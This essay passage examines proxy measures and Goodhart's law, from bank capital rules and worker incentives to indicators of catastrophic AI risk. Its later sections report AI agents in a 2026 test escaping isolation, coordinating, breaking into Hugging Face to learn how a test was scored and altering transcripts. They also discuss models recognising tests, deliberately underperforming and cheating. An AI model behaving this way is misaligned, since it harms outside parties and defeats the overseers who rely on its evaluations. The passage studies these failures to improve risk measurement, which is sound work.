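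After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, concluded that banks had been required to hold too little capital to absorb their trading losses. In May 2012 it proposed replacing value at risk with *expected shortfall*, the average loss in the worst cases (Central Banking, *Basel Committee proposes scrapping VAR*). For the trader above, the average loss over the worst 1% of outcomes is about £900 million, and it grows in proportion to the amount of insurance sold. The committee kept the change in its final standard, saying it would capture extreme losses more prudently (quoted in FindKnowDo, *Basel Committee Tightens Capital Requirements for Market Risk*).

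The mathematician Paul Embrechts objected, in *Mooted VAR substitute cannot be back-tested, says top quant*, that supervisors could not properly check expected shortfall against results. Value at risk is easy to check by counting days. If a bank's one-day figure is right, losses should exceed it on two or three of the 250 trading days in a year. Expected shortfall is the average size of those losses, and ten years of trading produce only about 25. If 24 of them are £10 million and one is £1 billion, the average is about £50 million, but without the largest loss it would be £10 million. Statisticians have since devised tests for expected shortfall, but no test can make up for the shortage of extreme days.

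The switch still looks right to me as a matter of incentives, if less clearly as a matter of measurement.

 

Value at risk was easier to check, but a trader could keep it at zero while the danger grew tenfold.

### Rewarding the task that managers can measure

People can also undermine a proxy without cheating, by spending their time on whatever is rewarded. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when several tasks in a job compete for a worker's effort, a stronger reward for the task that managers can measure draws effort away from the others.

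Suppose a technician has 40 hours a week to divide between routine equipment tests, which managers count, and looking for unusual faults, which they cannot measure. She takes pride in both, and after h hours on either task the next hour gives her a satisfaction of 20/h. Without a bonus she spends 20 hours on each. If managers add a bonus worth 1 per hour of testing, she shifts her time until the last hour on each task is worth the same:

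20/t + 1 = 20/s, with t + s = 40,

where t is the time she spends testing and s the time she spends searching. The solution is about 28.3 hours of testing and 11.7 of searching. The measured task rises by 41% and the unmeasured one falls by 41%. If accidents mostly start with unusual faults, the bonus has made the plant more dangerous. (BP's injury rate at Texas City had the same blind spot, since it did not cover the condition of the equipment.)

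Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus for a measurable task may be small, or zero, when the same worker also does an important task that is hard to measure. This is one explanation for why so many employers pay fixed salaries. Employers can also split the job, so that one technician earns a bonus for tests and another searches for faults on a fixed salary. The result depends on the tasks competing for the worker's attention. If testing a machine also makes its faults easier to notice, a bonus for tests can increase both testing and fault-finding.

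### When aiming at a proxy produces real progress

Let G be the target, measured so that higher is safer, and let M = G + X be the proxy on the same scale. Any change then satisfies

change in G = change in M − change in X.

Aiming at the proxy produces real progress if and only if the error grows by less than the proxy does. There are several ways to show that the error grows by less.

The most secure protection is a limit on the error that holds everywhere. If the proxy is never wrong by more than e in either direction, any measured improvement larger than 2e must be partly real. For example, if surveyors measure levees to within 3 centimetres, a levee whose measured height rises by 10 centimetres has actually risen by at least 4, however much the town wanted a good result. The test in the theorem by Cross and colleagues limits only how often the proxy can be badly wrong, so the proxy can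 still be completely wrong in a few places.

Even without a limit on the error, using the proxy to choose among existing options can still work if large errors are rare enough and do not cluster among the worst options. As the surrogate endpoints showed, an action that changes the proxy must also change the target. It must also not do more harm in some other way.

People who respond to a measure will usually improve it in whatever way is cheapest. Suppose a plant can raise its inspection score by making repairs, and the first point costs £10,000, the second £20,000, the third £30,000 and so on, because managers do the easy repairs first. Faking a point with false paperwork costs £65,000, including the risk of getting caught. The first six points will come from repairs and the rest from false paperwork. A proxy can therefore work well for years and then fail, even though nobody has changed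 the rules or become less honest.

Asteroid survey completeness meets these conditions unusually well. An astronomer can't invent an asteroid, because others will look for it at its predicted position. Finding real asteroids is the only practical way to raise the figure.

### Protecting a proxy under pressure

Manheim (2020) argues in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that some distortion is unavoidable whenever people use a metric naively. The available remedies reduce the distortion, but each has drawbacks.

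Using several measures helps if their errors are independent. With the heavy-tailed error from the table, a single measure is too high by more than 10 about once in 4,800 cases. Two independent measures are both too high by that much about once in 23 million. An agency gets this benefit only if it requires a good score on each measure, because one very large error can still dominate an average. The benefit also disappears if the measures share a cause of failure, such as a falsified maintenance log that feeds both. Majka and El-Mhamdi list combining metrics as a promising subject for future work but do not prove that it solves the problem.

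A proxy that includes everything that matters can still fail if the weights are wrong. Cross and colleagues give the example of an automated restaurant manager whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. If the objective puts too much weight on meals, the manager may serve as many as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

Keeping a measure secret makes it hard to game, but people can't work towards a standard they don't know, and they can't easily challenge a bad result. It is better to publish all the requirements and keep secret which ones the inspector will check. Suppose there are 200 requirements and each inspection covers ten chosen at random. A plant that meets only half of the requirements has less than one chance in a thousand of passing all ten checks. Managers who want to pass reliably have to meet nearly all 200.

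Limiting the pressure means accepting a good score instead of seeking the best one. Cross and colleagues recommend research on *quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 1% of options, so no option is more than 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be in a random choice from the full set. In the example with the spike, the quantilizer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of landing in the sliver, and otherwise the true value is at least 0.99. How much protection this gives depends on the full set, and it would give little if a tenth of the options were disastrous.

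Other limits can fail completely. Developers often penalise a language model for moving too far from its original behaviour, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty does not work if the reward has a heavy tail. For example, a model that gets a reward of a million on one reply in 100,000 raises its average by ten, while nearly all its replies stay the same and the penalty stays small.

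It is also hard to know when to stop optimising a proxy. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports that in many simulated environments, optimising an imperfect proxy beyond a critical point lowers true performance. Researchers can locate that point in a simulation because they know the true goal. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues from the results on heavy tails that there should be a limit on how far anyone optimises general-purpose AI, but the same results imply that the right limit depends on a tail few people can measure.

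Audits make gaming a proxy less profitable. If faking the paperwork for a repair saves a plant £95,000 and the fine is £2 million, faking loses money on average once the chance of detection exceeds about 5% (95,000/2,000,000). The auditor has to check something closer to the target than the proxy is, for instance by taking a generator apart instead of rereading its test records. For a rare catastrophe, nobody can audit the target itself, so an audit can catch false records but may miss accurate records of a measure that no longer tracks the danger.

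Finally, regulators can retire a measure that has stopped being reliable. Goodhart's experience suggests how to detect this, because £M3, which the Bank of England was watching most closely, became unreliable while M1 did not. A regulator can track a second measure that carries no reward. If the rewarded measure keeps improving and the second one stops, the improvement is probably no longer real. This works only as long as nobody starts to reward the second measure.

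Replacing a measure makes new figures hard to compare with those of past years, as changes of definition did in the American count of nuclear precursors. Developers of AI benchmarks must likewise choose between keeping the old benchmark and losing the comparison whenever models approach the maximum score. Publishing both measures for a few years preserves some of the comparison, although people will by then have less reason to take the old one seriously.

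## A worked assessment of indicators for catastrophic risk from AI

There is no agreed proxy for the risk of an AI catastrophe, but people who disagree about the risk tend to cite the same kinds of evidence: what AI systems can do, how they score on safety tests, what has already gone wrong, and the probabilities that experts estimate from this evidence. The target here is the probability that AI systems kill at least a tenth of humanity within the next ten years, either because someone uses them for that purpose or because people lose control of them.

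### The length of task a model can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes the best-known measure of what they can do. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have each model attempt the same tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they then fit a logistic curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. In simplified form,

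P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the person's time and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. A 27-hour horizon does not imply that a model can be relied on for a day's work. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 7 hours, and 99% only on tasks of up to 16 minutes.

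The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, whereas a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks affects both. When METR revised its task set in January 2026, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. The revised set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only five of them and estimates for the rest.

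The same proportional increase in task length can also add different amounts of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between task lengths of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

There is also a dispute about whether the measure describes real work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's chart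 with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI. At 80% success, the extrapolation gave 26.7 hours for September, 133 times the figure of about 12 minutes from the company's data. Some of that gap may come from the method, because Naam converted a different index into METR's units and real workloads include tasks that no one could finish, but only a very large error would explain all of it.

As a proxy for catastrophe, the time horizon measures what a system could do, not what it would do. A low horizon is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't finish an hour's work can't run a month-long attack by itself. For some years this gave developers a reasonable argument that certain risks were bounded. The argument gets weaker each time the horizon doubles, and it never covered large teams of agents (models that act on their own over many steps) or a person using a model for one difficult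 part of a plan.

Holding back a more capable model removes one means of doing harm, so improving this proxy probably reduces catastrophic risk to some extent. But holding the model back also deprives defenders of help in finding and repairing software weaknesses.

Commercial pressure pushes scores up, so a warning indicator based on them errs on the safe side. But if a high score brings restrictions, a developer would prefer a low one, and a model might learn to underperform. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes a check for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. An automated review of the model's reasoning helped persuade METR that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, although the review also found many instances of cheating.

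The measure can show that people are wrong about capability. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, when METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. METR had so few tasks hard enough to test the model that the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, though it comes from different tasks.

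### Safety benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a standard set of questions or situations that should reveal whether a model would behave badly, for instance by lying, helping a criminal or deceiving its developer. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested how far safety scores differ from general capability. They combined each model's results on ordinary capability tests into a single score, then correlated that score with safety scores across many models. For several benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness, the correlation was around 0.8. A developer could therefore report progress on safety just by training a larger model, the practice the title refers to. Other measures, such as the tendency to flatter users, did not improve with capability, and on tests of hazardous knowledge the more capable models were more dangerous.

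Those models are now more than two years old, but the check is still worth making. If a benchmark's scores correlate highly with capability, they can't show whether safety research contributed anything. The benchmark may still be accurate, since more capable models may really be more truthful. A low correlation proves little by itself, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability.

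Later work found that models can often tell when they are being tested, a problem that a better choice of questions may not solve. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1, the best model scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained an OpenAI model not to act covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models often reasoned that they were being tested, which itself made covert action rarer, and the researchers could not rule out that this explained part of the fall.

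A hypothetical model shows how large the effect could be. Suppose it misbehaves in 0.1% of cases when it recognises a test and in 5% of cases otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. The measured rate is

0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.08%.

If further training raises recognition to 98% and changes nothing else, the measured rate falls to about 0.2%. The score improves fivefold, but the model still misbehaves 5% of the time in real use.

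Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of the funder Open Philanthropy, described this difficulty before there was much evidence for it. His *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (2022) gives four reasons why a good test result may mislead, and illustrates each with an analogy.

- Lance Armstrong passed drug tests for years because he was good at hiding his doping. Training that makes a model look honest may have made it honest, or better at deception.
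- King Lear's daughters were loving until he gave them power. A model may behave well while people can still correct it and differently once they can't, and nobody can safely stage that situation as a test.
- Medical researchers who could experiment only on mice would learn a limited amount about people. In the same way, the models of 2022 were too weak to show the behaviour that worried him most.
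- Planning for systems far more capable than humans resembles planning for first contact with extraterrestrials, because methods that worked on earlier systems could fail without any visible sign.

Karnofsky expected the mouse problem to be temporary, and it has eased a great deal, since researchers can now study deception and unauthorised coordination in real systems. But more capable systems make the Armstrong problem worse, because they are better able to behave differently when tested. Karnofsky wished that AI safety research could resemble car safety research, where a crash test is a fair guide to a real crash. Cars generally behave the same way in tests as on the road, although Volkswagen programmed some of its diesels to pollute less during emissions tests.

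Even an accurate average can hide the failures that matter. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google built *Humanity's First Exam* from 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average dropped to 86% when the researchers counted only questions that a model got right across repeated tries and close variants. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) expresses reliability in "nines", defined as −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the chance of success, so 97% is 1.5 nines and 86% is less than one. The exam doesn't test safety, but the gap affects benchmarks of both capability and safety. Most benchmarks report neither a model's best performance, which matters for dangerous abilities because an attacker can keep trying until something works, nor its worst, which matters for good conduct.

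A bad safety score therefore deserves attention, but a good one is weak evidence of safety, and even weaker when the developer has trained the model against similar tests. The rare-output methods described earlier don't solve the problem of test recognition.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Incidents avoid part of this problem because nobody stages them, although the best-documented one began inside a test. In July 2026 OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a set of hacking exercises, about a third of which were impossible by mistake. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated found a way to exchange messages. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every exercise, but they expected the scoring program to detect it, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the program. Around 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company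 that hosts AI models and data, where they expected to find details of the scoring. They ran code on dozens of its servers and took full control of one.

Three investigators had six days of supervised access for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Basu, 2026) reports that the investigators found no agent that alerted OpenAI, and that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined. The record of the incident is uncertain because of these alterations and because the investigators, who had too much material to read, relied on AI models that sometimes missed evidence or made confident mistakes.

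By the definition used for nuclear plants, this was a precursor to a catastrophe in which people lose control of AI systems. The agents escaped their confinement, worked together, attacked an outside company and concealed some of what they did, and their developer did not notice for days. A catastrophe would require at least three more steps. Agents would have to keep running after people started looking for them, gain enough computing power, money or machinery to resist being shut down, and pursue a goal that led them to kill people on an enormous scale.

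A precursor score would multiply the probabilities of these three steps. Someone who gives each step a 1% chance gets one in a million, while 30% for each gives 2.7%, which is 27,000 times higher. Unlike a generator's failure rate, these probabilities can't be estimated from test records, and a single improvement in ability could make all three steps easier at once. Nobody can yet derive a conditional probability for this incident from evidence, so any figure is a personal estimate.

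The number of agents involved is weaker evidence than it seems. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, notes that two of the company's models were involved, so the agents were copies of very few systems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) reports that most of the agents under test never found the message board, but more than 90% of the 533 active on it during the attack took part. Their participation looks like the result of one shared cause, much as the three meltdowns at Fukushima count as one accident. Adding more agents of the same kind to monitor one another may therefore provide little protection.

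The way the attack ended gives no reason to trust OpenAI's safeguards. Most of the agents stopped on 12 July for reasons nobody has explained, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI's alarm did not go off until 19 July, after agents in a separate test had gained administrator access to one of the company's computing clusters.

The incident's value as an indicator of catastrophic risk depends partly on what the agents were trying to do. Most of them attacked Hugging Face for information about how a test was scored, which is the kind of gaming Goodhart's law describes, and they showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, objects to the word "rogue" as an unhelpful way of treating software like a person. The objection is fair, and the word doesn't explain the cause. But an agent that will break into a company to improve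 a score is dangerous even without ambition. It is still unknown whether training could produce the same persistence in pursuit of a larger goal.

Incidents are harder to count consistently than to describe. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, or about one per 47,000 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute found unauthorised actions against real targets in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. The second rate is nearly 4,000 times the first, but the tests, the models' internet access and the definition of an incident all differed, so the two rates are almost useless for judging which models are safer.

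Reporting is another weakness. Newton (2026) stresses in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* that no American law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. In September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had made about 17,000 edits to a German wiki in May and June, and the company then confirmed an earlier intrusion into another software service. So the apparent rise in incidents during 2026 is partly due to more people looking for them. Reports from victims are harder for a developer to suppress, and Hugging Face reported its intrusion five days before OpenAI confirmed responsibility.

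Incidents have nevertheless changed minds, which is the fourth thing a proxy should be able to do. The economist Joshua Gans had argued that society should wait for evidence of harm before slowing AI down. After reading the investigators' findings, he wrote in *It's worse* (Gans, 2026) that the time to act had come.

### Turning scores into probabilities

The remaining approach asks experts to estimate the missing link between test scores and harm. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about man-made epidemics. The median specialist gave a 0.3% annual chance of such an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most participants did not expect that result until after 2030. The researchers then found that an OpenAI model had already achieved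 it by April 2025.

Anyone who had agreed with the median should then have raised their estimate fivefold. This is better than quoting the test score alone, because the forecasters committed to a rule before they knew the score. The conditional trees described earlier work the same way. But the factor of five is still a judgment. Answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it, and an epidemic that kills 100,000 people is thousands of times smaller than the target catastrophe.

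Other researchers break the judgment into parts. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray and colleagues (2025) gave experts the results of a hacking benchmark and asked for probabilities of harm. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks. For each one, human experts and language models estimated how a given benchmark score would change the number of attackers, the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from each factor's range to produce a range for the total risk.

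Splitting a judgment into factors makes it easier to criticise, but the uncertainties accumulate. Suppose a model multiplies five factors, each of which could be three times too high or too low, and its central estimate is 1%. If the errors are independent, the combined error is typically a factor of about 3^√5, or 12, which gives a range from 0.09% to 12%. If all five errors go the same way, perhaps because the same experts supplied every number, the factor is 3^5, or 243.

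These ranges also cover only the scenarios that somebody thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) considers this the main obstacle. It starts from a standard insurance model, in which expected annual loss is the frequency of events multiplied by the average loss from each. An insurer can estimate both for house fires. For AI, the paper divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has imagined. An estimate based on history includes only the first group.

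Carpenter and colleagues propose that one team should write detailed scenarios and a separate team of underwriters should estimate the probability and cost of each, so that the people who write the scenarios don't also judge how likely they are. The American government already asks insurers to do something similar for terrorism. In one exercise, insurers had to estimate their losses from a radioactive bomb in Atlanta. Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to restrain both exaggerated fears and complacency. It would identify some catastrophes that nobody had imagined, although nobody can tell how many would remain.

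Modelled risk is the only one of the four indicators in the same units as the target, so people may mistake it for an estimate of the target. It can help them choose between safeguards. In the epidemic study, the median specialist thought that safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders would bring the 1.5% back down to 0.4%. The same specialists gave both figures, so the predicted reduction can't confirm that the safeguards would work. If a regulator set a legal limit on modelled risk, developers would have a reason to choose experts who gave low numbers.

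### Measuring contributing factors instead

Hendrycks and Mazeika doubt that safety work should have to show a direct link to a particular catastrophe. Analysts of industrial accidents used to look for a root cause and a chain of events leading from it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that, in complex systems, this approach leaves out feedback and conditions that make many different failures more likely. The conditions they list include an organisation's attitude to safety, the resources of its safety team, the cost of adding safeguards, competitive pressure and the number of false alarms staff must handle.

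Some of these indicators can be measured now. OpenAI's alarm went off 12 days after the agents set up their message board. A developer could stage harmless breakouts and record how long its staff take to notice, as a plant operator tests a backup generator. Faster detection should help regardless of what the agents are trying to do, so an improvement in drills has a good chance of carrying over to real breakouts. It would be less useful against agents that recognised the drill.

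The weakness of the approach is that people can claim almost any work indirectly affects a contributing factor. A company can double its safety staff without giving them the authority to stop a release. Hendrycks and Mazeika warn that safety research can backfire when it also makes systems more capable, and they want researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. They also calculate that each extra nine of reliability makes a permanent catastrophe ten times rarer, but this relies on the simplifying assumption that failures occur at random and at a constant rate. A system that behaved well until it had the power to do otherwise would break that assumption.

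A sceptic can accept every measurement in this section and still deny that the indicators are good evidence about the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. No such catastrophe has occurred, so we cannot check the indicators against one, and the July attack did no major damage. This is a strong objection to converting the indicators into a probability. It is a weaker objection to using them to test narrower claims, such as a developer's belief that it would notice if its agents escaped. The verdicts below take both uses into account.

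| Indicator | Does it vary with the target? | Does improvement carry over? | Does the link survive pressure? | Can it show its users to be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizons | Partly. Some attacks require long tasks, but ability is not intent. | Partly. Holding back a model removes a means of harm and a means of defence. | For now. A low score becomes attractive once a high one brings restrictions. | Yes, about capability and within months. |
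| Safety benchmarks | Weakly. Many scores follow general capability. | Unclear. Training may improve conduct or only the recognition of tests. | Poorly. Developers can train against them. | Mostly in one direction. Bad scores are informative and good ones much less so. |
| Incidents | Yes for severity, but counts depend on who is looking. | Partly. Repairs close known gaps and may leave the cause in place. | Poorly while disclosure is voluntary. Victims' reports hold up better. | Yes. The July attack disproved specific beliefs about containment. |
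| Modelled risk | Only as far as the experts are right. | On paper. The same experts estimate the risk and the benefit of safeguards. | Poorly. The result depends on who chooses the experts and scenarios. | The inputs can be wrong visibly. The final probability cannot. |
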